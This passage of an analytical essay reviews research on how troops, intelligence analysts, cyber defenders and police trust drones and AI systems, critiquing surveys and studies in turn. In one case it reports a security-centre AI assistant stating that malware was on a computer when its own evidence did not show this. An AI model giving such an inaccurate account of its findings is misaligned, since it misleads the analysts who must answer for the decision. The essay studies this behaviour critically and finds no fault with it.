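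Another criticism is that the sample may have been biased in the opposite direction. The researchers had not surveyed pilots because a pilot's career might depend on which aircraft the services bought. But Anderson and colleagues point out that roughly half of the Marines' controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft. If many of them took part, the sample included people with some of the interests the researchers had tried to exclude.

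The most serious problem is the snowball sampling, in which participants refer the researchers to others, who are often friends with similar views. The standard test for a difference between two averages treats each answer as independent. If 20 controllers from one unit share an opinion, their answers carry less information than 20 answers from strangers, so the p-values understate the uncertainty. Anderson and colleagues asked for more advanced statistics, beginning with logistic regression. That would have helped to separate the effect of experience from that of branch of service, for example, but it would not have made the sample representative.

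A skewed sample probably distorts the 90% figure more than the difference between 90% and 63%, because whatever made these respondents favour pilots would have affected both answers. The finding that preferences shifted with the kind of danger is therefore more reliable than either percentage.

Macdonald and Schneider acknowledged that their survey was a snapshot of a snowball sample and that views might have changed since 2015. They also said they had set out to explain perceptions, not to establish whether those perceptions were correct. This describes the survey fairly, but the original article had also urged policymakers to reconsider "their apparent commitment to an unmanned future". Such advice needs evidence that the troops were right, or at least that their doubts would affect how they fought. The critics had only magazine summaries to work from, and Anderson and colleagues ended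 their article by asking to see the questionnaire. The full study, *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*, came out in 2019.

### Trust in a pilot or in a machine

Anderson and colleagues compare the Reaper to the remote-controlled instruments that surgeons use to operate from a distance. A human crew works with the aircraft, and the controller talks to that crew. In their view, the study was therefore about trust between humans and provided little evidence about machines that act by themselves. They add that the survey covered only one family of drones, so it could not support predictions about uncrewed aircraft in general.

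The critics are right about this, which limits what the study can show about automated systems. The Reaper automates part of the flying, but a person chose the target and released the weapon. The original article concluded that troops would be reluctant to delegate decisions to machines, but it was extrapolating from a system that hardly did so. For the same reason, the critics can't treat the thousands of Reaper strikes as evidence that troops trust machines.

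The respondents doubted whether a person thousands of miles away would care enough and see enough. Some described drone crews as "coffee-drinking gamers". But in a Mitchell Institute podcast, a drone crew member says the mental strain of close air support is the same as in a crewed aircraft, because lives are at stake and the crew can hear the controller. The controller cannot see that strain, so the controller and the crew can form different opinions of the system that connects them.

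Danger to the pilot may also matter less than respondents thought. One controller told the researchers that pilots who are afraid won't come. Askonas and Howard point out that this is an argument for drones, whose crews can ignore the danger to the aircraft. They add that insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had never shot down a fixed-wing aircraft on close air support, so respondents had only imagined the high-risk scenario.

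Controllers in 2014 may have had good reason to doubt drone crews, whom the Air Force may not have trained enough. Anderson and colleagues report that since September 2001 Air Force Predators had received less than 4% of the training time per flight hour that fighters received. They offer this as a reason controllers might have preferred other aircraft in the past, and say that training had since improved.

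### Stated preference and strike records

The critics' other main evidence comes from the campaign against Islamic State, which began in the summer of 2014, during the survey. Macdonald and Schneider define trust as willingness to use a drone, and Anderson and colleagues show that controllers used drones often. The Air Force's main drone wing carried out an average of 1,576 strikes a year in 2014 and 2015, most of them under a controller's direction. Its strikes rose by 74.9% in 2015.

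Strikes by crewed aircraft also rose quickly, so the growth in drone strikes alone does not show a preference for drones. Their share of all strikes is more informative. Drones carried out about 7% of strikes in 2015 and 9% in 2016, while flying about a third of the Air Force's sorties in the region. On those figures, the average sortie by another aircraft produced at least five times as many strikes as the average drone sortie. Drones spend much of their time watching and carry fewer weapons than a fighter, so this gap does not necessarily show distrust.

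Drones also contribute to strikes that the records credit to others. According to the same article, Predators and Reapers played a part in 50,301 of 61,723 strikes (81%), and more than 1,500 times they used a laser to guide a weapon that another aircraft had dropped. The Center for the Study of the Drone (2020) also describes how even unarmed drones enable attacks by other weapons. A controller with a jet and a Reaper overhead may use both, but the survey could not record this because it asked for a choice between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

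In response to the near-90% finding, Anderson and colleagues cite Sirte in Libya, where over 70% of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning near enough to friendly troops to risk injuring them. Some landed within 25 metres. Each danger-close strike needed the ground commander's explicit permission, which proves that commanders would accept a drone strike at that range, but not that they preferred one. A comparison with the survey needs the share of danger-close strikes that Reapers carried out, not the share of Reaper strikes that were danger close. Suppose Reapers made 100 strikes, 70 of them danger close, while jets made 1,000, of which 300 were danger close. Reapers would then have made only 19% of the danger-close strikes (70 of 370), even though 70% of their own strikes were danger close.

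The battle for Manbij in Syria provides a better comparison, because Predator and Reaper drones made about 40% of coalition air strikes there. They suit fighting in a city. The Hellfire missile has a small warhead, and a Reaper can circle for hours, whereas the smallest guided bombs that jets usually carried could kill friendly troops or civilians near the target. Anderson and colleagues conclude that controllers simply match the weapon to the job. That explains Manbij well, but even this record does not list which aircraft were available for each request, so nobody can tell whether controllers chose drones or accepted whatever was overhead.

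The record on friendly fire has a similar gap. Askonas and Howard found one documented case in Iraq and Afghanistan of a drone hitting American troops, compared with dozens by crewed aircraft, but they acknowledge that crewed aircraft were more numerous. If crewed aircraft had caused 30 incidents and drones had made 8% of the strikes, we would expect two or three drone incidents if the risk per strike were equal. The one documented case is below that, but a count of one or none would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The record doesn't support the fear that drones are especially dangerous to their own side, and it only slightly supports the view that they are safer.

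The survey and the records can both be right, because the survey asked controllers what they would like and the records show what they accepted. The survey probably reached many ordinary controllers at a time when most of their missions used crewed aircraft. The records come largely from later urban battles and from controllers who had drones available. Together they make it very unlikely that American troops refused to depend on drones, and fairly likely that around 2014 many would have chosen a crewed aircraft if they could. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), published after the exchange, still called the evidence for a trust gap "contested". To settle the matter, researchers would need records of each request for support, the aircraft available and the one the controller chose.

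### Small drones and autonomy in Ukraine

The Reaper is no longer typical of drone warfare. Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022 and, by 2025, 4.5 million first-person-view drones a year, which are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers by watching the picture from the drone's camera, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. QOSHE's *America's Drone Delusion* (2025) reports that small drones cause up to 70% of casualties on some parts of the front. Schneider has also moved away from the survey's central contrast. At a Hoover Institution event in March 2025 for a book she wrote with Macdonald, she criticised the habit of thinking about a fighter with a pilot and one without, because it hides what uncrewed weapons can do that crewed ones cannot.

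In Ukraine the drone pilot often belongs to a ground unit and shares its danger, so the complaint about distant crews applies much less. Troops can also seldom ask for a crewed aircraft such as the A-10 instead. The question now is about trust in software, which critics said could not be tested using the Reaper.

Jamming gives drone pilots a reason to rely on guidance software. When jamming cuts the radio link, a pilot can no longer steer the drone through the last part of its flight, but the software can keep it on a target the pilot has already picked. A pilot with the call sign Mex described hitting what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away and thought he would have missed without such help, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which relays a Reuters report.

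Ukrainian units seem wary of letting software choose targets. An interviewee who had talked to units across the branches told GZERO Media that all of them said they did not trust the technology yet and wanted humans in the loop. The same person said that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI and did not put ethical questions first, which suggests that the units' doubts were about whether the software works. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also finds that autonomy in the air is only partial and that human oversight is still critical in decisions to attack. However, software is starting to make some decisions within an attack. Euromaidan Press (2025) reported that Ukrainian forces had flown more than a hundred missions with software that lets a group of drones decide among themselves which strikes first.

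This evidence consists of second-hand summaries and remarks by a few pilots, and nobody appears to have published a survey of Ukrainian troops comparable to the American one. *Autonomous Weapons and Soldier Morale* notes that direct testimony from soldiers in this war is scarce. Reporters may also miss pilots who stop using guidance software because they find it useless.

Ukraine has gone further at least once, sending ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut in about mid-2024 with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They killed two Russian soldiers without a human choosing the targets. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the manufacturer confirmed the test in June 2026, adding that it was a one-off and that Ukraine's rules currently forbid full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. An order to destroy everything makes sense only where there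 are no friendly troops, so nobody on the Ukrainian side had to trust the drones to tell the two armies apart.

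## Intelligence analysts, cyber defenders and police

Intelligence analysts have far fewer results than pilots from which to learn whether their software is reliable. A drone pilot who uses guidance software sees within seconds whether the drone hit its target, and news of lives saved raised F-16 pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS. An analyst whose software links a phone number to a smuggling ring may wait months to learn whether the link was real, and may never find out. Analysts therefore have to judge software by other evidence, such as how it reached its answer, who built it and whether an independent source agrees.

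Analysts also have to convince other people. A minister may ask why an analyst thinks a phone belongs to a smuggler, and a defence lawyer may ask a detective the same question in court. Even an accurate program is of limited use to an analyst or detective who can't explain its conclusion, because they will take the blame if it is wrong.

### How intelligence staff gained and lost trust

Dorton and Harper (2022), in *A naturalistic investigation of trust, AI, and intelligence work*, collected stories from people who had worked in US intelligence. They used the critical incident technique, in which the interviewer asks about a particular event instead of general opinions. Each participant chose an AI system from their own work and described something that had made them gain or lose trust in it. The researchers then checked each story for about a dozen factors, such as reliability, usefulness,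 false alarms and fear of losing one's job.

The study covered 30 incidents from 29 people. The most prominent factors were how well people could understand the system and how well it performed. Most incidents involved at least two factors. Dorton and Harper define trust as an attitude, following Lee and See, but also as the degree to which someone is willing to depend on another. A story about lost trust may therefore describe a change of opinion or a decision to stop using the system.

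In *Trustable AI*, an earlier article, Dorton and Harper counted the factors that came up in the first nine naval stories, four about gaining trust and five about losing it. Understanding the system, or failing to, came up in eight of the nine, including all five about losing trust. Usefulness came up in six. Errors and false alarms came up only in stories about losing trust (three of them), and a colleague's recommendation only in stories about gaining it (two). Nobody mentioned predictability. One participant explained that submarine warfare is ambiguous anyway, so nobody expects certainty from a tool.

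Understanding the software helped even when it was poor at part of its job. One signals intelligence collector showed something close to calibrated trust. This person knew that a system was good at flagging signals worth examining but bad at identifying them, so they kept using it to find signals, identified them another way, and were happy with the system.

In another story, a junior sailor on an aircraft carrier off Virginia reported a dangerous aerial threat, and the tactical action officer nearly sent the crew to battle stations before realising that the threat could not be there. The sailor didn't know that someone had set the software to label every contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. The officer lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and their whole section, and they needed nearly half the deployment to win it back. People who pass on a machine's wrong judgement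 can lose a superior's trust, so junior staff have good reason to be wary of judgements they can't explain.

Other people's dealings with a system also affected trust. In *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Dorton (2022) found 27 examples in the same 30 incidents. Ten concerned whether users or subject experts had helped develop the software, and seven concerned the people who prepared its data. One participant lost trust because analysts labelling the training data "had to make a call" on every item and could not answer "I don't know". In four cases, people who were not using the AI confirmed or contradicted its output. Two participants lost trust because colleagues depended on the AI so heavily that they could no longer spot its mistakes.

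Analysts lost trust in one AI system after their readers put too much trust in a wrong figure it had produced. The system produced the figure quickly, but the analysts needed a month or more to work out the real answer. By then the readers had "already latched on" to the AI's figure, and the analysts had to ask them to tell their bosses it was wrong.

Trust can also be hard to repair because a user who has lost it may use the system less and so have fewer chances to see it work. MITRE (2024), a US research organisation, repeats the account of a user who had lost trust in a system, then spent hours a day searching its reports for relevant information and used it less often.

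The critical incident technique favours memorable changes in trust. It leaves out software that people used for years without thinking about it, and it cannot show how often people trust a system they don't understand. Surprise alone may also lead people to say they lost trust because they did not understand the system. So the study shows that intelligence staff consider explanation important, but not that adding explanations would improve their judgement. Dorton is also cautious about the social findings, and notes that badly prepared data may just be a sign that the system will perform badly.

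### What analysts need and what senior officials ask for

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, has studied the analysts who use AI and the officials who read their reports. Its 2022 report, *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, concentrated on analysts. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the researchers found that explanations of machine learning tended to focus on the mathematics. They recommended different explanations for data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies, and wanted analysts to help test prototypes.

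In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) looked at how analysts should pass on AI-based findings. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned the work. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including analysts and other officials, and ran a tabletop exercise with 16 senior officials.

Analysts and assessment staff saw AI mainly as a way to read more. Time pressure forces them to leave out sources, and one participant warned that being unable to use AI could lead to "intelligence failure". To judge a system's output, participants wanted accurate citations they could follow to the original material, a record of the model's past performance, and time to experiment with it. Good past performance may not continue, however, as Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine-learning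 models got worse over time as real-world conditions diverged from their training data.

In the exercise, the senior officials dealt with a fictional threat to an election, using assessments that supposedly drew on a machine-learning system. They questioned these assessments much harder than they would normally question intelligence. None of them liked depending on a model that nobody could interpret, and they asked for confirmation from sources that people could check. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to establish why. A few asked how engineers had trained and tested the model, but others could not have used the answer. One official knew so little about the subject that they did not feel "confident enough to make a decision".

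Analysts therefore wanted the means to check the software, while officials mostly wanted to know that somebody competent had checked it. The officials asked for an expert in the room, a briefing beforehand and a formal scheme for approving models. These wishes are compatible, but the officials' demand for confirmation creates more work for analysts. Checking AI output by hand can take up all the time the AI saved. It may also be impossible, since a main attraction of AI is its ability to find patterns in more data than any person could read.

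One solution is to use the AI's finding as a lead. The officials were willing to start an investigation based on such a finding, but not to take drastic action on that evidence alone. The signals collector in Dorton and Harper's study used software in the same way.

Analysts and officials also need different amounts of detail. One participant told Hughes and colleagues that a report "has gone wrong" if readers need any skill to interpret it. The researchers propose that analysts reduce the technical measures to two, accuracy and consistency over time, and combine these into one confidence rating. This rating would feed into the standard terms that British analysts already use to express probability, and a technical annex would be available on request. Caveats could be lost in this process. Lord Butler's 2004 review found that key British assessments before the Iraq war, which did not involve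 AI, had failed to reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them.

The exercise is better evidence of what officials ask for than of what they would do in a crisis. The officials knew researchers were watching, and those with technical knowledge led the conversation. The exercise also took place in January 2024, and Hughes and colleagues expected officials to ask for less assurance as they got used to AI.

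### Why an experienced analyst may ignore an alert

Accuracy is especially misleading when a system is meant to detect something rare. Suppose a computer network records 100,000 events a day, ten of which belong to attacks. An alert tool flags nine of those ten, but also 1% of the harmless events.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of an attack | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |
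| Total | 1,009 | 98,991 | 100,000 |

The tool classifies 98,999 of the 100,000 events correctly, so a supplier could truthfully call it 99% accurate. But only nine of its 1,009 alerts are real, which is less than 1%. A minister who heard "99% accurate" might wrongly assume that an alert was almost certainly real.

If each alert takes five minutes to check, the day's alerts take 84 hours. Four analysts working eight hours each can check 384. If they pick alerts at random, they will find between three and four of the nine real ones on an average day.

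Now suppose that 600 of the false alerts come from nightly backups, which look like theft because they send large amounts of encrypted data. A security manager described this problem in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of cyber-defence staff discussed further below. An experienced analyst recognises the backups and closes those alerts unread. The team can then check 384 of the remaining 409 alerts and will find more than eight of the nine real ones, more than twice as many as before.

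A new analyst can't safely do the same. If one backup alert in 200 were a real attack, or about three a day, there would be about a 5% chance that 600 alerts in a row were harmless, so one quiet day isn't enough to rule out that rate. After a month of quiet days, or 18,000 harmless alerts, the highest rate that can't be ruled out falls to about one attack every ten days. The experienced analyst has a sound reason to ignore these alerts, but a newcomer who copies the habit is relying on the analyst's word.

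Ignoring alerts during backups can be a sound habit, but an attacker who knows the team does this could steal data then without the analysts noticing. Checking a few of these alerts at random each week would give the analysts some chance of finding out.

### An AI assistant in a university's security centre

Much of this work takes place in security operations centres, whose staff watch an organisation's networks and decide which alerts to pursue. Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent about 14 months in one at a large US university for *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), and two of them, both doctoral students, worked regular shifts as analysts. The team built an AI assistant that gathers evidence about an alert from the centre's systems and drafts a report. A human analyst still had to close each case and answer for the decision.

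The researchers offered the assistant to experienced analysts for the last four months and studied the 108 cases in which the analysts used it up to the end of July 2026. Six analysts took part, but three handled 100 of the cases. The analysts chose when to use the assistant, so these were not typical alerts. The study measures reliance (what analysts put in their final reports) more directly than trust.

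At first the assistant gave its search results as text. The text was correct, but analysts were unwilling to accept it, and one insisted on repeating every search. They used the assistant on only three cases in more than four weeks. The researchers then had it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and analysts used it on 105 cases in the next nine weeks. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of those reports. Analysts had always attached screenshots to their own reports, and the language model could not make up the screenshots because separate software captured them.

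Other things, such as growing familiarity with the assistant, may have contributed to the increase, and three cases are too few for a proper comparison. Still, the analysts' behaviour makes sense because they have to defend their conclusions, and a screenshot lets them check the evidence in seconds and show it to a reviewer.

A genuine screenshot can still support a false conclusion. In one case, an alert included a background link about a known piece of malware. The assistant looked it up on a real page, then reported the malware as though it were on the computer in question, although nothing in the evidence showed that it was.

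Analysts relied on the assistant's evidence more than on its judgement. Banstola and colleagues report that analysts used all or part of its text in 91% of cases but agreed with its verdict in 67%. In 34 cases, the analysts deleted the action it recommended.

| Assistant's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 cases) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
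| Uncertain (40 cases) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 cases) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Most disagreements arose because the analysts knew what was normal on their network, the same kind of knowledge that lets an analyst ignore backup alerts. Fifteen of the 26 "uncertain" cases that they closed as benign involved a tunnel that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Such a tunnel looks suspicious in isolation, but students at a university set them up routinely. The assistant had no source for that fact.

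Analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts in the top row. They may have been right every time, but nobody independently rechecked the cases, so an attack that both the assistant and the analyst missed would count as agreement. The study therefore can't distinguish calibrated trust from automation bias where a mistake would matter most. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time, but the baseline for that figure was the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took without help.

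### Analysts and security chiefs

Thurner and colleagues give a wider view, though they asked people about AI and did not watch them use it. Between January 2025 and April 2026 they interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, mostly in Western Europe, for an average of 79 minutes. The interviewees were seven analysts, nine engineers, three specialists who test defences by attacking them, and six managers or chief information security officers. All had used large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers turned away three volunteers who had not, so the study leaves out people who avoid these tools.

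Most participants valued the models for writing reports and summarising news of threats, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," one said. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes research on actual use with similar results. Over ten months, 45 analysts used GPT-4 mainly to help them interpret commands, scripts and data, and kept the decisions for themselves.

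Role mattered most on the question of whether to let software respond to an attack by itself. One analyst thought automated action was too risky. Another thought delay was worse, because if the software locks an innocent person's account, "the admin can unlock it the next day". The security chiefs said that billions of alerts a day left them no choice but to automate. One of them, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used a language model to handle cases where one account logged in from two distant places at times too close together for anyone to have travelled between them.

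The chiefs may have been thinking about a different problem, because they are responsible for the cases nobody had time to open as well as those the analysts are working on. Based on the second analyst's argument, the two groups might agree to let software lock accounts, since a locked account is easy to restore, but that argument would not justify letting the same software shut down a hospital's network.

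Participants also expected the main danger to change as people hand more work to language models. Conventional tools give analysts too many false alarms, but participants worried that relying too much on language models would make them miss real attacks. Analysts see false alarms and can recognise them, but they may never see an attack that a model has wrongly dismissed. The 38 benign verdicts that nobody checked at the university could include such an attack.

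### Police and border officers

Police investigators have the same difficulty with late feedback, and must also meet legal standards. *Designing trustworthy machine learning systems*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, studied criminal investigators to learn what conditions experts would need before using a model's predictions in high-risk decisions. It also examined how machine learning could affect investigators' responsibilities. An account of responsibilities can't establish how often detectives follow a prediction, but it helps explain why they might refuse to. A detective who searches a house because of a prediction may later have to justify the search to a judge. The head of innovation in counter-terrorism policing whom Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard interviewed likewise wanted to be able to check a system and know its limits.

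Border officers can face as high a proportion of false alarms as cyber analysts do, because the people they are looking for are so rare, and their errors affect members of the public. Suppose a camera compares 50,000 travellers a day with a watchlist and five of them are on it. If the system finds all five but also wrongly matches one traveller in every 1,000, it will produce about 55 matches, about 50 of them wrong. An officer who trusts every match will stop about 50 innocent people a day, while one who has seen dozens of mistakes in a row may let through someone on the list.

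The border officer has an advantage over the intelligence analyst because the traveller is present with a passport. A second look at the photograph takes less than a minute and will expose many of the system's mistakes. A detective whose software predicts that a suspect will reoffend has no comparable check. If police act on the prediction and no crime follows, they still won't know whether it was right.

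## Cadets, staff officers and senior officers: does rank matter?

American officer cadets trust military AI more than senior officers do, according to two surveys from autumn 2023 that used the same method. But the cadets were much younger and had far less experience, so the gap may have little to do with rank. Other surveys covered cadets in Australia and staff officers in Finland, but they asked different questions in different years.

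### An experiment with senior officers

The most detailed evidence on senior officers comes from *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). In October 2023, Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed nearly 100 officers studying there or at the Naval War College. The US armed forces draw their future generals and admirals from such officers. Most were aged 36 to 55, and most held field-grade ranks (major to colonel) or the naval equivalents.

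Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. This definition is narrower than willingness to depend on a system when its failure would have bad consequences, although he adds that trust also involves vulnerability. The survey simply asked officers to rate their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust).

It was a conjoint experiment in which each officer read nine scenarios. All of them described a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI-based technology to fight an enemy of similar strength. A computer then chose nine features at random. An officer might have read these two:

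| Feature | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Ground | Air |
| Purpose | Strikes | Intelligence collection |
| Precision | Substantial | Maximum |
| Control | Fully autonomous | Shared by human and machine |
| Civilian casualties | 20–22 | 0–2 |
| Friendly soldiers saved | 200–220 | 0–2 |
| Contribution to the mission | High | Medium |
| Regulation | None | International |
| Also used by | China | France |

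If an officer gives scenario A a 2 and scenario B a 4, nobody can tell which feature made the difference, so Lushenko compared averages across more than 800 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, where an original rating of 3 becomes .50, the average was .59 for fully autonomous systems and .68 for systems under shared control. The computer chose the other features at random, so both groups of scenarios had about the same mix of platforms, casualties and so on. The difference of -.09 is therefore the average effect of full autonomy, equal to a drop from about 3.7 to 3.4 on the original scale.

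Lushenko describes these effects as changes in the probability of trust, which is misleading because the officers gave ratings. An effect of -.09 may reflect a few officers lowering their ratings a lot or many lowering them slightly, so it does not mean that nine fewer officers in every hundred trusted the system.

### What changed the officers' ratings

| Change in the scenario | Effect on the 0–1 scale | Effect in points on the 1–5 scale |
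|---|---|---|
| Highest civilian casualties instead of 0–2 | -.31 | -1.24 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +.11 | +.44 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | -.09 | -.36 |
| International regulation instead of none | +.09 | +.36 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +.07 | +.28 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +.05 | +.20 |
| Ground or space platform instead of air | No clear effect | No clear effect |

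Officers answered fairly consistently. When Lushenko showed them the same scenario at the beginning and end, their answers matched 87% of the time.

They trusted systems under shared control more than manually operated ones, so they did not simply want as much human control as possible. They objected mainly to autonomy in attacks, and their trust fell by .12 when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable.

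The officers wanted some outside rules, but it made little difference whether those rules were international or American. Average trust was .67 with international regulation and .66 with US regulation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lushenko emphasises international regulation, but his results do not show that officers preferred it.

The large effect of civilian casualties is harder to interpret. People normally decide whether to trust a system before they know what it will do, but these officers already knew how many people had died. Some may have been judging whether the operation justified the deaths. For example, one officer would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers, which is a moral judgement and has little to do with reliability. Precision, autonomy and regulation are more informative about trust, because a commander can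 know about them before using a system.

The officers were also less distrustful than some of Lushenko's descriptions suggest. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, he wrote that they could be sceptical of working with AI, but their average ratings were around .65 (3.6 out of 5), above the midpoint. Even fully autonomous systems averaged .59. The average fell to .47, just below the midpoint, when civilian casualties were worst. The officers were selective about which systems they trusted, which counts against the idea that military people accept whatever machine they are given. However, they were senior officers rating systems on paper, and nobody was ordering them to use any.

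Lushenko reports that trust varied by rank only to a limited degree, and suggests that senior officers share a strong professional culture. He gives no figures for this in the body of the article. Nearly everyone in the sample was at a similar stage of a successful career, so it can show little about how a lieutenant differs from a colonel.

The study was also too small to compare ranks precisely. The averages for full autonomy and shared control each have a margin of error of about .03. If the officers had been split evenly between majors and colonels, a difference in how strongly the two ranks reacted to full autonomy would have needed to be about .12 or more for the study to have a good chance of detecting it. That is larger than the average effect of full autonomy.

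### Battlefield scenarios and strategic advice

The article's title and conclusions are about strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war and how to end one. But the officers read about an Army technology that might carry out strikes, relay communications or protect troops, not one that advises on strategic decisions. Lushenko also describes the results as evidence about trust during crisis escalation, although in every scenario a large war was already under way.

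He had previously presented the same data as evidence about the battlefield, in an article that the Modern War Institute published and Brookings also ran as *Trust but verify* in January 2024. That description fits the scenarios better, because some of the features would make little sense for a strategic adviser. Testers can measure how often a weapon identifies the right target, but they can't measure the precision of a recommendation to blockade a port in the same way.

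Lushenko argues that the results probably apply at every level of war. Senior officers have to connect battles to campaigns and campaigns to national aims, so they may judge AI by similar standards at each level. This is plausible, but his evidence from Britain is weak. He cites a study of senior officers there as showing that they use similar factors to judge AI in tactical, operational and strategic decisions.

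That study, by Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, was about human augmentation, the use of science or technology to take a person's body or mind beyond its normal capabilities. Miron and colleagues held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving personnel about how important and appropriate nine ethical principles were, including informed consent, privacy and human dignity. Their results may help to explain how military people think about ethics, but they don't show whether British officers trust AI.

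Lushenko accepts that researchers who doubt his argument could repeat the experiment with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. They could describe a system that recommends a blockade and vary its record in past crises, whether it explains its reasoning and whether human planners agree with it. The 16 senior British officials in the tabletop exercise faced a situation closer to this one. They wanted confirmation from sources that people could check, which was not among Lushenko's nine features.

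### Four types of AI-enabled warfare

Another survey by Lushenko did distinguish between tactical and strategic uses. He carried it out at the same two colleges, also in October 2023, so some officers may have taken part in both. In Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, he divides AI-enabled warfare into four types:

| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
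|---|---|---|
| Tactical decisions on the battlefield | Centaur warfare | Minotaur warfare |
| Strategic decisions about the war | Mosaic warfare | Singleton warfare |

The names of the tactical types come from Greek myth. A centaur has a human's upper body on a horse's body, so the name describes a human directing a machine. A minotaur has a bull's head on a man's body, so the name describes a machine directing humans, for example by deciding where a patrol goes.

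Four groups of officers each read about one type of AI-enabled warfare, while a fifth read about AI with neither the level nor the oversight specified. Trust was 18.8% lower for singleton warfare and 10.5% lower for mosaic warfare than in the fifth group. Only the singleton result was statistically significant in both of Lushenko's analyses. Officers therefore seemed to prefer human oversight of strategic AI, but even then they may have trusted it less than AI in general.

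This makes it risky to treat the conjoint results as a measure of trust in strategic advice, since officers may respond differently when a question mentions strategy. The officers' trust also differed from their support, particularly for minotaur warfare, which they supported more than they trusted.

Officers with more education trusted AI less. Senior officers have usually spent more time in higher education, so education could affect any comparison between ranks. If senior officers trust AI less, the reason might be their education rather than their rank.

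Officers who thought that other countries' use of AI forced the United States to adopt it also tended to trust it more, but in the conjoint experiment it made no difference which country was using the technology. These results are compatible because every conjoint scenario named another country, so the experiment could show whether China had a different effect from France but not whether competition itself mattered.

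### American cadets

The best comparison between ranks comes from November 2023, when Lushenko extended the conjoint experiment to the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares American university students to become officers. Nearly 500 cadets gave more than 4,000 ratings. In the Modern War Institute article, he reports that the cadets trusted AI more than the war college officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission.

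The cadets may have understood that a less accurate system would hit more wrong targets, and accepted this in order to win. Lushenko does not think they were simply too optimistic about the technology. However, a cadet who has never dealt with the aftermath of a mistaken strike may find such errors easier to accept than a colonel who has. The survey cannot show whether the cadets' answers reflect different values or a lack of experience.

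Cadets may also use rating scales differently from officers. If they gave higher ratings to everything, they would appear to trust AI more even if they felt the same about it as officers did. Researchers could check this by asking both groups to rate a familiar weapon without AI, or a human crew doing the same job. If cadets rated those higher too, part of the gap would have nothing to do with AI.

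Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, also studied cadets. Their article, *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), questions the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI in future wars. Discussing the results with Sparrow and Henschke on the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko said that training could lead cadets to trust minotaur warfare, in which machines command people in combat, about as much as they already trusted AI for strategic decisions. He therefore thought they might be "digital immigrants" as much as "digital natives", people who have grown up with computers. If so, growing up with computers had not been enough to make them trust minotaur warfare.

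### Australian cadets

A much larger survey took place in early 2019 at the Australian Defence Force Academy, which educates future officers of all three services. In *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt report answers from more than 800 cadets, almost all aged 18 to 24, on whether they would be willing to deploy on a combat mission with potentially lethal robots. This question comes closer to measuring willingness to depend on a machine than a general trust rating does, though the cadets were only imagining the danger.

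About 94% were willing or somewhat willing if a human controlled every function of the robot. This fell to about 87% if the robot could perform some preprogrammed functions by itself. If it could decide how to use force in certain areas without direct human oversight, only 52% were willing, 17% were unsure and about 32% were unwilling.

The last robot could set its own tasks in any environment and learn from its mistakes. The share of cadets who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with it was 48.2% in the Army, 50% in the Air Force and 41.9% in the Navy, or about 47% overall when weighted by group size. These figures do not support Galliott and Wyatt's conclusion that a significant majority would refuse. The researchers could reach a majority only by counting some undecided cadets as unwilling.

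The word "robot" may have put some cadets off. About 3% were unwilling to deploy even with a robot that a human fully controlled. Galliott and Wyatt point out that the Australian forces already use machines with comparable functions, such as remotely operated gun turrets, and doubt that the cadets would refuse to serve in a unit that had them.

Navy cadets were less opposed than the others to the most independent robot. Service at sea can't explain this, because most of their military experience had been alongside Army and Air Force cadets. Perhaps the Navy attracts different people, or perhaps its cadets imagined a robot on a ship while Army cadets imagined one walking beside their platoon. Either way, members of different services can differ before they have worked in the environment assumed to cause the difference.

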